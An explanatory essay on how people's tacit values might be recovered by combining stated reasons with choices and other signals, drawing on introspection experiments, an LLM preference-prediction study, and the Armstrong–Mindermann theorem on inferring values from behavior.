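# Combining Behavioral Evidence with Stated Reasons to Recover Values People Cannot Articulate

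## What is an inarticulate value, and why might reflection miss it?

An inarticulate value, or tacit value, is something a person cares about that guides their choices or feelings but that they cannot state, or state wrongly. Such values are a practical problem for anyone trying to serve other people's wishes, from doctors and survey designers to the builders of AI systems, because the usual way to find out what people want is to ask them. Researchers in psychology, economics and AI have tried to address this by considering what people say alongside other evidence, such as what they choose, how long they take to choose and how their bodies react. The problem is also philosophical, because some proposals would have an AI serve what people would want after careful reflection, and reflection that relies on reasons may miss values a person has no reasons for.

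Ruth spends most Saturdays with her friend Colin. When a colleague asks why, she says that Colin makes her laugh and lives round the corner. Neither reason fits what she does. She says her friend Meg is funnier, and Meg lives closer, but Ruth keeps putting Meg off. When Colin moved across town, Ruth started taking a forty-minute bus to see him. She goes most often after weeks when everybody at work has wanted something from her. Suppose she cares about company that asks nothing of her, though she has never said so. That would explain why she takes the bus to see Colin and neglects Meg.

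Ruth could be in any of three conditions, and each calls for different help.

She may have no words for the value. She knows there is something about Colin's company, but if the colleague pressed her, she would say only "it's just easy." A good guess from someone else might give her the words, because she would recognize the description when she heard it.

Ruth may instead have the wrong words and sincerely believe her story about the jokes. This is harder to spot from outside than a shrug, because her colleague gets a confident answer and has no reason to look further. It also does harm when someone acts on it. A cousin who believes her explanation will buy her a season ticket to a comedy club, and the evenings there will tire her out.

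Or she may not have noticed that she favors Colin. She thinks she divides her weekends about equally, so she never asks herself why she favors him. If somebody showed her a calendar, she might be able to explain it easily.

A pattern of choices is not by itself a value. Ruth might make her bus journeys because Colin has the better sofa, or because she is afraid of hurting him. Something is a value of hers only if she cares about it, and we can't tell whether she does from the journeys alone.

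### Polanyi and tacit knowledge

The word "tacit" comes into this subject from the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) pointed out that a cyclist knows how to stay upright but cannot tell anyone how she does it. She may have no idea, or "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea", and still ride perfectly well. Polanyi's example already includes both of Ruth's conditions, having no words and having the wrong words.

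In Polanyi's explanation, the cyclist attends to the ride and relies on many small muscular acts, which she is aware of only through their joint result. Similarly, people recognize an acquaintance at a glance, yet any description they could give would fit millions of strangers. Attending to the parts can even make someone lose the meaning of the whole. Someone who repeats the word "table" twenty times while listening closely to the sound finds that it stops meaning anything. The parts need not be unconscious. A skier racing downhill is intensely aware of controlling every part of her body but still could not state the principles that keep her balanced.

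Polanyi was writing about knowledge, so applying his idea to values is an analogy. It fits Ruth fairly well, since she attends to the afternoon as a whole and relies on cues (a silence, a question Colin does not ask) that she would struggle to list. The analogy breaks down when we try to test the value, because a cyclist with a bad theory of balance can still check her skill independently by seeing whether she falls off, while nobody has a check that simple on whether Ruth is living by what she cares about.

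A similar idea appears in current AI research. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) use "articulability gap" for the part of a shared preference that written criteria fail to capture, but they do not claim that the gap is tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense.

### Choices, words and signals

A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from what a person chooses, as an economist could do from how Ruth spends her Saturdays. A stated preference is a ranking the person reports when asked, such as Ruth saying she would rather see Colin than Meg. A stated reason is the explanation she gives for that ranking, such as "Because he makes me laugh." People can report their ranking correctly but give the wrong reason for it, as Ruth does when she has the wrong words for why she prefers Colin.

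Choices are useful evidence of inarticulate values because people don't need words to make them. Revealed preference theory holds that an observer can infer a person's values or goals from behavior. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of the work on aligning AI with human values has adopted this assumption without considering alternatives. Most of the 94 papers it examines never define values and use preferences in their place. But *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) notes that revealed preferences can be irrational or malicious, or rest on false information. They can also be adaptive, since people who live with poverty or discrimination may lower their hopes to avoid disappointment and then choose accordingly. Ruth, for example, might spend her Saturdays in exactly the same way if she had given up on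 ever having a livelier circle of friends.

People can state values that their choices don't reveal. Ruth has never had to decide between living near Colin and taking a job abroad, but she can say something about that choice. She can also say that she regards one of her habits as a mistake, which counting how often she does it would not show. But people struggle to express values without concrete examples, according to the review *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025). Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, argues that direct, emotionally neutral questions, the standard format in surveys of what people would pay to protect nature, are poorly suited to some environmental values, especially ethical ones. So a respondent may seem inarticulate partly because of how the question is asked.

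Implicit signals are evidence about a person's valuation that is neither a choice nor a statement, such as response time, heart rate, facial expression or brain activity. For example, Ruth's shoulders drop when she sits down in Colin's kitchen. She doesn't decide to do that and may not know she does it, so her theory about the jokes is unlikely to distort it. But such signals are hard to interpret. Shoulders also drop in a warm room, and a heart can race from delight, dread or climbing stairs.

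### The idealized target

Someone who wants to help Ruth could aim at an idealized target, which is what she would want under improved conditions, such as more knowledge and more time to think. They don't have to take her choices or her words as final.

The most relevant version here is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which Yudkowsky (2004) proposed as the thing a powerful AI should serve. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* begins with a man called Fred who wants a diamond and decides on box A, when the diamond is in box B. His "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was. CEV extends this idea to humanity and to much larger corrections. The AI would work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and had grown up farther together, and would act where those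 wishes agree.

The diamond case illustrates knowing more. Thinking faster covers the plan a person would prefer after another week's thought. Growing up together adds the influence people would have on each other. Being more the people we wished we were covers conflicts inside one person. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. An AI that could look into Fred's mind would find that he hates Steve and that the stated reason is a rationalization. It would also find that Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to be free of hatred one day. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition.

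Fred's hatred guides his decision and he describes it wrongly, so it looks much like Ruth's fondness for undemanding company. Finding a hidden motive therefore does not settle whether anyone should serve it.

### How deliberation in words tilts the result

An idealized target needs some procedure to get from the actual person to the improved one. Yudkowsky imagined starting from a readout of the person's brain-state or a model of their mind, so CEV may avoid some of the problems described below. A more modest procedure would start from what the person says. We could give Ruth a month, a library and thoughtful people to argue with, ask her to write down how she wants to live, and use what she writes as the target.

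The bias begins with what Ruth writes down. If she has not noticed her value, she leaves it out. If she has no words for it, she writes "Colin, easy company", a short line among many fuller ones. If she has the wrong words, she lists humor and does not sense that anything is missing.

Next she compares the entries, and the clear ones have an advantage. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, draws on psychologists' work on cognitive fluency, the felt ease of processing an idea. People more readily accept an idea as true when it is easy to process. Nguyen describes a relative who went on a long European vacation with two friends who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. The friends skipped the opera because it offered too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not met their daily goal. They had a number for steps but none for art or friendship, and Nguyen guesses that they never decided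 steps mattered more.

Then other people ask Ruth to defend what she has written. She can support "I should see more of my family" with a paragraph of argument, but for Colin she has only a feeling that grew out of years of Saturdays. Kulveit (2022), in *Limits to Legibility*, compares this with AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo searches through sequences of moves, which anyone can inspect, and evaluates positions with a neural network whose estimates depend on a huge number of past games and are extremely difficult to explain. Kulveit observes that AlphaGo could present part of its reasoning, "but not the most important part". If the discussion keeps only what survives argument, Ruth will be under pressure to drop Colin, however much he matters to her.

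Nguyen gives a lightly fictionalized example of this happening among people who chose their own goals. Humanities faculty at a university met to decide what to demand from the administration, and settled on a 5 percent increase in faculty positions soon and a 20 percent increase in the representation of people of color over the long term. Nguyen also wanted to push for creative work and a diversity of intellectual interests, but nobody could see how to track those over the years, so the group left them off the list.

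Finally, the written list becomes the starting point for further thought and may change the person who wrote it. *Knowing What One Wants* (Lawlor, 2009) summarizes the philosopher Charles Taylor's view that putting an emotion into words helps to shape it. Ruth may come to care more about humor because she has written that she does. Nguyen reports hearing many people say that they started wearing a Fitbit for health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten that larger goal.

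Some of these steps are easier to repair than others. The pull of fluency is a bias, and a procedure that makes people think better might train it out of them. The difficulty of writing values down and then defending them comes from the format, so more time or a bigger library would do little to help. The lost value is also not always remote. Yudkowsky measures the "distance" of an extrapolation by how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person, and by that measure Ruth's value is close, because she would agree with it as soon as somebody said it aloud.

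Asking people for reasons can be useful because some feelings they cannot justify are prejudices, and this is one of the better ways to catch them. The argument can therefore claim only that how easily a value can be stated is a poor guide to its importance, not that every feeling people can't explain should count. But asking for reasons can also let through feelings that it should catch. Fred's hatred would easily pass a purely verbal procedure, because he can give a respectable-sounding reason about Steve hurting people.

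### Can reflection consult feelings?

An obvious objection is that this account oversimplifies reflection. People who think hard about their lives weigh arguments, but they also remember, imagine, and notice how they feel.

Lawlor describes Katherine, a young mother who is standing by her son's crib when she hears the words "have another" in her head and starts to wonder whether she wants a second child. Putting away clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. She feels something like envy when an acquaintance announces a pregnancy. She tries saying "I think I want another" and waits to see whether it still seems true. Katherine treats her feelings and images as effects and infers the desire that best explains them, a method Lawlor calls causal self-interpretation. In one version of the story, she notices that she only imagines a child just like the one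 she has, and concludes that she really wants to have him all over again. She has then corrected her first description of what she wants without outside help.

So reflection can sometimes recover inarticulate values, but Lawlor acknowledges that Katherine cannot be certain her inference is correct. A sense of ease afterwards is a good sign but not proof, because some people find not knowing so uncomfortable that they cling to the first answer they reach. Others never feel sure of any answer. Lawlor also limits the account to cases where no systematic barrier keeps a person from becoming aware of the desire.

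Reflection of this kind is enough only if, among other things, the relevant feelings arise while the person is reflecting. Katherine has the crib in front of her, but Ruth, alone with her paper, has no draining week behind her and may not feel the relief she feels in Colin's kitchen. Some feelings may arise only through experience. Nguyen, following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, describes trying out a goal and treating boredom or absorption as feedback about it. When rock climbing, for example, Nguyen was miserable while working up the standard scale of difficulty and happy after switching to elegant climbs, a discovery that took days of climbing.

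Ruth would also have to read her feelings correctly and keep looking after the first explanation that let her relax. Whoever ran the procedure would have to accept "this matters and I can't say why" as a finding and give it roughly its proper weight, instead of sending her back for a reason. She would have to remember enough to see the pattern, which includes invitations from Meg that she turned down and has since forgotten. A calendar would fill in some of what she forgot, but she would still have to work out what drew her across town. Experiments on introspection would have to test how far people can do all this.

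## What do choices show that stated reasons leave out?

Psychologists have been testing how well people explain their own choices since at least the 1970s, mostly with choices much smaller than Ruth's. In the famous early experiments, people gave explanations that could not be right. Later results are more favorable to introspection. The early and later results together give some idea of when a person's choices show something her stated reasons leave out.

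### Explanations that miss the cause

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking 52 passersby which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked why. When asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

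Nisbett and Wilson argue that people cannot observe the process that leads to a choice. When asked for a reason, people offer a theory about what would plausibly make someone choose that way, and their answer is correct only if the theory is. If so, a stranger who shares the theory should give the same answer. In one of their experiments, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The cut made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who saw the description only afterwards predicted nearly the same effect. Those who had read it in the scene seem to have been guessing about its effect on them, as an outsider would.

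The paper's general claim went further than its evidence. Nisbett and Wilson said they had mostly picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they added that their own predictions about what would sway people were no better. Critics objected that the two never defined the mental processes people supposedly cannot report. According to the encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson conceded in 2002 that the 1977 claims had gone too far.

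The stocking study has a further problem for anyone looking for values, because the influence that shoppers' reasons left out was not a value. A shopper who learned that she had picked a pair because it was on the right would hardly say that she cared about its position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the related objection that people who use the stocking case to discredit introspection have not identified what introspection is supposed to detect.

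Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, observed that Nisbett and Wilson's article was perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, yet no experimental program was continuing its work. Johansson and Hall had begun to do so the year before, using a card trick. An experimenter showed people two photographs of women's faces, asked which was more attractive, handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reason. In three of 15 rounds, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected face instead. People missed 87% of these swaps at the time and had still not noticed 70% by the end, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*. Some explained their choice with a feature that only the rejected face had, which cannot have been why they chose the other one. *Sad Facial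 Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that explanations for real and swapped choices did not differ significantly in how certain, specific or emotional they were.

Other teams have repeated this result, known as choice blindness. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computerized version in Singapore, in which people noticed 16.9% of the swaps. Their preferences also shifted toward the face they had supposedly chosen, but the shift did not last for days or weeks. In *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), researchers swapped the jams and teas that supermarket shoppers had chosen, and the shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps.

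But people may notice a swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between color photographs on a computer, then showed them all the pairs again and asked which results had been switched. People had spoken up about roughly 56% of the swaps during the experiment, and they later identified 83% of the ones they had let pass. Their pupils had also widened at those swaps. Ten people never objected during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the switches were part of it.

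When Grassi and colleagues used black-and-white faces, as in the original study, another 23 people later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. They may have missed the rest or forgotten them, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. A computer error is also easier to suspect than a card trick. So choice blindness is weaker evidence against self-knowledge than it first appeared, though it shows how easily people produce reasons on request. Eight of the ten who never objected said they had given reasons for choosing pictures they had not chosen.

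### When giving reasons changes the choice

In all these experiments, people explained a choice they had already made. A procedure that builds an idealized target from people's reasons would ask for the reasons first, so it matters whether explaining a preference can change it.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with experts'. According to a JoVE teaching video, the jams ranged from the best to almost the worst of 45 ranked by trained tasters. Students who rated the jams without first analyzing their reasons agreed fairly well with the experts; Neuroscience Marketing's *Paralysis of Analysis* gives the correlation as 0.55. Students who first analyzed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses, and those who analyzed their reasons again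 departed further from expert opinion. So did students who evaluated every attribute of every course, apparently because doing so made the courses seem more alike.

A student who prefers a low-ranked jam is not making a mistake, though. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) raised this doubt about the earlier work themselves in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, and judged choices by people's own later satisfaction instead of by expert rankings. They showed 43 women a Monet poster, a Van Gogh poster and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break." About half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each woman then picked a free poster to take home while nobody was watching.

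Of the women who had not analyzed their reasons, 95% took an art poster, compared with 64% of those who had. An average of 25 days later, a caller asked the women whether they had hung the poster, whether they planned to keep it, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. The women who had analyzed their reasons were less satisfied.

The women's written reasons may explain this. They gave about twice as many reasons to like the humorous posters as to dislike them, while their reasons about the art posters were more evenly split. Their ratings then closely followed their reasons, with an average correlation of 0.93. Wilson and colleagues think that the appeal of a Monet is hard to put into words, so the women adopted the opinion that their words supported. Once the poster was on the wall, they stopped analyzing it and their usual taste came back. Ruth would be in the same position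 if she planned her Saturdays from a written list and then missed Colin.

The evidence for this account is thin. The caller reached only six women who had analyzed their reasons and taken a humorous poster, and only one woman in the comparison group had taken a humorous poster. Women who analyzed their reasons and took an art poster were somewhat less satisfied than the comparison group, which the account does not predict. Direct replications of the jam and poster studies are hard to find.

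Wilson and colleagues expect analysis to do little harm when the real reasons are easy to state, as they probably are for a can opener. The women who had taken more art courses also seemed less affected. The researchers did not conclude that people should stop reflecting, and they cite evidence that focusing on a feeling without trying to explain it can leave people's attitudes undisturbed. This gives some support to the part of Katherine's reflection in which she simply notices what she feels.

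### When people describe their choices well

Policy capturing is a more exact way to compare what people say with what they do. Researchers ask someone to judge many options that differ in known ways, and fit a statistical model to the judgments. They then compare the weights in the model with the weights the person says she used. For someone choosing a home to rent, the simplest model is a weighted sum:

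V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

V is the home's overall value to her. Each x is the home's score on one attribute, such as size or kitchen quality, and each w is the weight that attribute carries in her choices. If she says traffic matters most but the fitted weight on traffic is close to zero, she has probably misdescribed how she chose.

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers running such studies assumed that everyone adds up attributes this way. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, argue that this assumption probably led them to misjudge how much people know about their choices. Many people take shortcuts, such as choosing by a single attribute. Morris and colleagues also fitted models of the common shortcuts and found that only 40% of people used the full weighted sum.

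Each participant made 100 choices, either between homes or between movies, and then reported how much weight they had given to each of nine attributes. The average correlation between the reported weights and the weights fitted to their choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for movies. About half of the participants in the home studies relied on one attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also described the home task to 147 decision scientists, whose average prediction was 0.44, lower than the correlation in either home study.

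The same project tested Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people know their own choices only as an outsider would. Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer, and paid observers for estimating the weights accurately. Participants' own estimates were still more accurate, with correlations higher by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies. They evidently knew something that the observers could not work out from the choices. This knowledge may have come from watching themselves choose or from remembering their own history, such as how much they hated living in a small flat.

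However, the task made introspection easy. Participants had instructions to pay attention to how they were choosing and a table that named every attribute, so they only had to say how much each one counted. Ruth has no table with a row for "asks nothing of me," though she might fill one in quite accurately if she did. The experiments so far are consistent with people being fairly good at weighing considerations that somebody else has named, and worse at identifying such considerations themselves.

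### Choices compared with written instructions

People who delegate to an AI system usually have to write a prompt that names what it should consider. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) tested whether an AI could serve people better by looking at their past choices.

Ellis and Huang first had 267 US adults make 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, shown with figures such as the average payment and the largest prize. Each participant then wrote a prompt describing their preferences for an AI that would choose for them among similar lotteries. They had to spend at least a minute writing and could look back at their choices. Next they decided whether the AI should receive their choices or their prompt. Finally they made 13 new choices themselves, without knowing that Ellis and Huang would use these to score the AI. Their bonus could depend on the AI's decisions,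 so they had a reason to write a useful prompt.

Ellis and Huang gave the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 different information about each participant and counted how many of the new choices it predicted correctly:

| Information about the participant | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The participant's own prompt | 71% |
| An AI-written description of the 13 choices | 73% |
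| All 13 choices | 74% |

An AI given no information about a participant already got 65% right, which left limited room for improvement. The prompt added six percentage points and the 13 choices added nine. A standard economic model fitted to the same choices scored 75%, which suggests that the AI used them reasonably well.

Two choices were enough to do as well as the prompt if they were informative. This held for choices between closely matched lotteries and for choices from a group designed to catch departures from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. The easy pairs revealed little about the individual because they included lotteries that nearly everyone would rank the same way.

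Those departures also help explain who benefited from showing their choices. According to expected utility theory, a person's preference between two lotteries should not change if both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. But someone might take $30 for certain over an 80% chance of $40, and then prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. Ellis and Huang counted up to four reversals of this or a related kind for each participant. With each reversal, accuracy fell by 4.1 points for the AI that had the prompt and by 2.6 points for the AI that had the choices. For participants with no reversals, the two AIs' accuracy did not differ significantly. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who reverse often may have more complicated preferences, which show up in their choices even if they would struggle to describe them.

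Overall, the choices worked better for 46% of participants and the prompt for 28%, with the rest tied.

### Could someone else find the words?

The AI-written descriptions are the most relevant result for values people cannot articulate. Ellis and Huang showed Claude each participant's 13 choices and the instructions the participant had received, then had it write the prompt in the participant's place. An AI working from that description did significantly better than one working from the participant's own prompt, and about as well as one that had the choices themselves. So what the participants left out could be put into words, but the participants did not write an equally useful description, even with the same 13 choices in front of them.

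People's prompts averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for Claude's, so some people may not have tried very hard. In Ellis and Huang's tests, another model, GPT-5.4, reached 74% when it worked from Claude's descriptions, which counts against the possibility that those descriptions mostly suit Claude. When GPT-5.4 wrote the descriptions itself, it reached only 71% and lost the advantage over people's own prompts, so putting someone's choices into words evidently takes some skill, even for an AI.

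A description that predicts someone's choices could still seem wrong to her, so some researchers ask people to judge the descriptions inferred about them.

The participants were also poor at judging whether their choices or their prompt would serve them better. Leaving out ties, 56% gave the AI the more accurate source, which is not significantly better than chance. Most people (82%) picked the source they expected to do at least as well as the other, so the problem was that their expectations were wrong. On average, those who gave the AI their prompt expected it to predict better than their choices, but it predicted worse. A designer therefore can't rely on users to say whether an AI should go by their words or their past choices.

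The designer's choice of model also matters. On a quarter of the questions, Claude's prediction from the participant's choices conflicted with its prediction from the prompt. When it had both sources, it followed the prompt in 67% of these conflicts, while GPT-5.4 did so in 49% of its own. Ellis and Huang suggest that the companies' different training methods explain the gap.

A three-point difference in lottery predictions is weak evidence about moral values. Lotteries have exact odds and prizes, and people can make dozens of similar choices in half an hour. Someone deciding whether to move a parent into a care home may have no comparable past choices for an AI to learn from. In one survey, people's stated motivations also did better than their choices.

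The scoring also favored choices, because Ellis and Huang tested each AI on further choices of the same kind. An AI got credit for copying a participant's habits, including any that the participant would call mistakes. Suppose a woman writes that she wants to stop gambling on long shots, and then gambles on one. An AI that followed what she wrote would get that question wrong. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when words and choices diverge, such as when immediate rewards tempt the person or the person wants to look good. To say which AI served the woman better, someone would have to decide whether the gamble was a lapse or what she really wanted.

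## Why can values not be read from behavior alone?

Watching the woman gamble again would not show whether her first gamble was a lapse. If she gambles every Friday for a year, she may love long shots, or she may keep giving in to an urge she would rather not have. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this ambiguity affects every attempt to infer someone's values from behavior alone.

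They describe a person in two parts. A reward function, R, gives a number to each act in each situation, saying how much the person values it. A planner, p, turns the reward function into behavior, and it contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behavior, π, and has to find a pair that fits it:

p(R) = π

For any behavior and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward function into that behavior, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behavior anyway. Inferring values from behavior alone is therefore like trying to name two numbers when you know only that they add up to ten.

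### Three readings of the same Saturdays

Suppose Ruth takes the bus to Colin after every draining week and stays home after every quiet one. Here are three accounts of what each act is worth to her:

| | Rational, reward R | Anti-rational, reward −R | Habit, no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draining week, bus | 8 | −8 | 0 |
| Draining week, home | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Quiet week, bus | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Quiet week, home | 5 | −5 | 0 |
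| How she chooses | Takes the highest | Takes the lowest | Follows a fixed list |

A rational Ruth takes the bus after a draining week because she values the trip at 8 and staying home at 2. An anti-rational Ruth has the opposite values, −8 and −2, but always picks the option she values least, so she also takes the bus. A third Ruth doesn't care either way and follows a habit of taking the bus after a draining week and staying home after a quiet one. All three make the same journeys, but a friend who wanted to help would buy the first Ruth a bus pass and try to keep the second off the bus. Nothing the friend did about Saturdays would matter to the third.

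The anti-rational reading is less silly than it sounds, because opposite motives can produce the same sensible act. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that only four tens would beat. Bob has been playing confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want the money and have worked out that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and his confidence has persuaded her that he has the tens. In this hand, the reward function for one motive is exactly the negative of the reward function for the other.

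We could learn which it is by watching Alice play a hand when she knows Bob's cards. But that test assumes that Alice goes after what she wants when she has the facts. Without that assumption, we could explain her next hand in as many ways as this one.

More data of the same kind therefore doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation. Each new situation adds rows to Ruth's table, and we can extend all three accounts to cover them. If we knew that Ruth was rational, new choices would steadily narrow down what she values, but we have to learn her values and her mistakes from the same acts.

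Knowing how a person works inside may not reveal their values either. In a blog post on the theorem, Armstrong imagines a simple machine that presses one button until an outsider flips a switch, after which the machine presses a different button. Even though we know its whole program, we can't say whether the switch coerced the machine, freed it from a constraint or changed what it enjoys.

### Does the simplest explanation win?

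Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this rule, Occam's razor, would let an observer infer values from behavior. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not help much. Adding two minus signs to a program for the rational Ruth turns it into a program for the anti-rational Ruth. The habit reading is also very short, since it only lists her behavior and sets her values to zero. An account that most people would find reasonable has to be longer, because it must say which of her acts are mistakes and how big the mistakes are. For example, people offer more for goods after seeing an irrelevant high number, a bias called anchoring. A full account would have to state how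 strong this effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The last step is the weakest. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the habit reading is close to the shortest and that reversing the signs adds almost no length, provided the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly, but they only conjecture that the reasonable account is longer. Even a long account could be the shortest way to generate Ruth's behavior, if her behavior comes from wants and biases. Physicists face a similar puzzle, since "the laws of nature are a list of everything that happens" also fits all the data, yet preferring simple laws has worked well for them.

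Even if that objection succeeds, the reversed signs remain a problem. The rational reading would be shorter by only two minus signs, and a different programming language could remove that difference. A difference that small is a poor basis for deciding whether to put Ruth on the bus or keep her off it.

### How a stated reason can break the tie

Suppose Ruth comes home and says, "I'm glad I went." If we assume that people are usually glad about what they value, the anti-rational reading fails because it implies that she is glad about what she values least. The habit reading also fails because it implies that she has nothing to be glad about.

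This is a normative assumption, meaning that it classifies some features of a person as values and others as errors, and that it cannot be derived from behavior. The essay *Normative assumptions* discusses the related assumption that people's stated regrets are accurate. It also distinguishes regret about an outcome from regret about one's own decision. If the gambler says "I wish I'd won," she gives us no reason to think that betting was wrong by her own standards, but if she says "I knew it was stupid when I did it," she is describing a lapse.

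But talking is behavior too. An anti-rational Ruth might say she was glad because that would mislead anyone trying to help her. Her words favor one interpretation over the other only if we assume they are reliable, and nothing she says can establish that. People lie and misjudge themselves, and asking them which of their statements are true only produces more statements that may be false.

The experiments on introspection suggest assuming as little as possible about how well people know themselves. Saying "I'm glad I went" takes less self-knowledge than saying "because he makes me laugh." An observer who trusted only her statement that she was glad could rule out two of the three readings, then use her trips to investigate what she is glad about.

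What counts as a bias also depends on normative assumptions. *Normative assumptions* imagines shoppers who offer less for something after hearing a low random number, which nearly everyone would call an error. The shoppers might instead offer less because the seller has insulted them, or has done so on a public broadcast. The change in price could be identical in all three cases, but *Normative assumptions* treats the last as perfectly rational. We distinguish these cases by our view of what is worth caring about.

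People do not always agree on which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational choice in a lottery problem, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Participants in Ellis and Huang's experiment reversed themselves on lotteries of the same general kind, so even they might have changed their minds about whether those reversals were mistakes.

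### How much does the theorem matter in practice?

Some critics think the theorem is true but not very important, because people often infer each other's wishes correctly. One commenter on Armstrong's post gave the example of picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich, when they could have stabbed themselves. On the anti-rational reading, they wanted to stab themselves. The commenter thought this was reason enough to reject that reading, and that "plenty of natural assumptions" would rule out other absurd ones.

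Armstrong replied that ruling out any one absurd reading is easy, but that a vast number of others would remain. Anyone who added enough assumptions to rule them all out would in effect have written the right answer by hand. Nobody had stated the natural assumptions in enough detail to do this, and Armstrong has since worked on spelling them out. Another commenter suggested assuming that people are good at getting what they want. A reply pointed out that if our actions were unwittingly making a terrible future more likely, a machine with that assumption might infer that we wanted that future.

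Most systems that learn from choices already contain an assumption of this sort. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula, known as Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

P(c) is the probability that someone makes choice c, and E[U(c)] is the value they expect from it. β measures how closely their choices follow that value. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is large they almost always take the option with the highest expected value. Reversing the signs of both β and U gives the anti-rational reading again, with every probability unchanged. Engineers exclude this reading by requiring β to be positive.

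That requirement is hard to object to, but the formula also treats all errors as random. Someone who means to go to bed at eleven but stays up until one makes the same error every night, so a system using the formula would infer that he values being up at one. Adding a list of known biases would help only with those biases.

Other models put their assumptions into a prior, a starting estimate of what people tend to want and believe. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes a model that combines such a prior with a person's behavior and assigns a probability to each set of values that might explain that behavior. But the paper argues that people can communicate only some of their values through their behavior, and that the rest are hard to predict because human values don't seem to reduce to simple principles.

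The critics are right that the theorem is no reason to stop inferring values from behavior. The sandwich example is easy to interpret because everyone brings the same assumptions to it, but the gambler example is harder because reasonable people bring different ones. Many inarticulate values are likely to resemble the gambler example, since people can't easily confirm a value they can't state.

### Priorities that concern the whole pattern

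Even an observer with sound assumptions can collect the wrong kind of choices. To learn how someone wants an automated system to make decisions, researchers often show her one case at a time and ask which of two outcomes she prefers. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) shows that this method can miss some of what she wants when she judges the system by several priorities at once.

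Their simplest example has two goods and two recipients. Suppose the goods are food parcels and the recipients are a woman's cousin and a stranger. The woman cares a great deal that each of them gets something, and she slightly favors her family. If only equality mattered, who should get the first parcel would depend entirely on who gets the second. If the stranger gets the second, the cousin should get the first, and vice versa. When she is asked about the first parcel alone, her egalitarian reasons are equally strong on both sides, so they cancel. Only her slight preference for family is left, so she says "my cousin." She says the same about the second parcel.

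A system that learned from those answers would give both parcels to the cousin. If she gives equality nine-tenths of the weight and family one-tenth, one parcel each would score 0.95 by her own priorities, and both parcels to the cousin would score 0.1. Flanigan and Si prove that no number of these one-case questions could reveal a priority that cancels out exactly. The proof assumes she weighs every possibility for the other parcel equally. A real person might guess where the other parcel is going, but then her answer would depend on a guess that nobody recorded.

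A system can also miss a preference for proportional shares in a subtler way. Someone who wants the cousin to get 51% of the parcels over time and the stranger 49% would slightly favor the cousin in each case. A system that considered each answer separately could match all her answers by always choosing the cousin.

Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to state their priorities first and then interpreting their choices in light of those priorities, though they have not yet built a full method for doing so. The stated priorities would supply information that choices about single cases lack. However, people would have to be able to name their priorities, so this approach could still miss a sense of fairness that someone cannot put into words.

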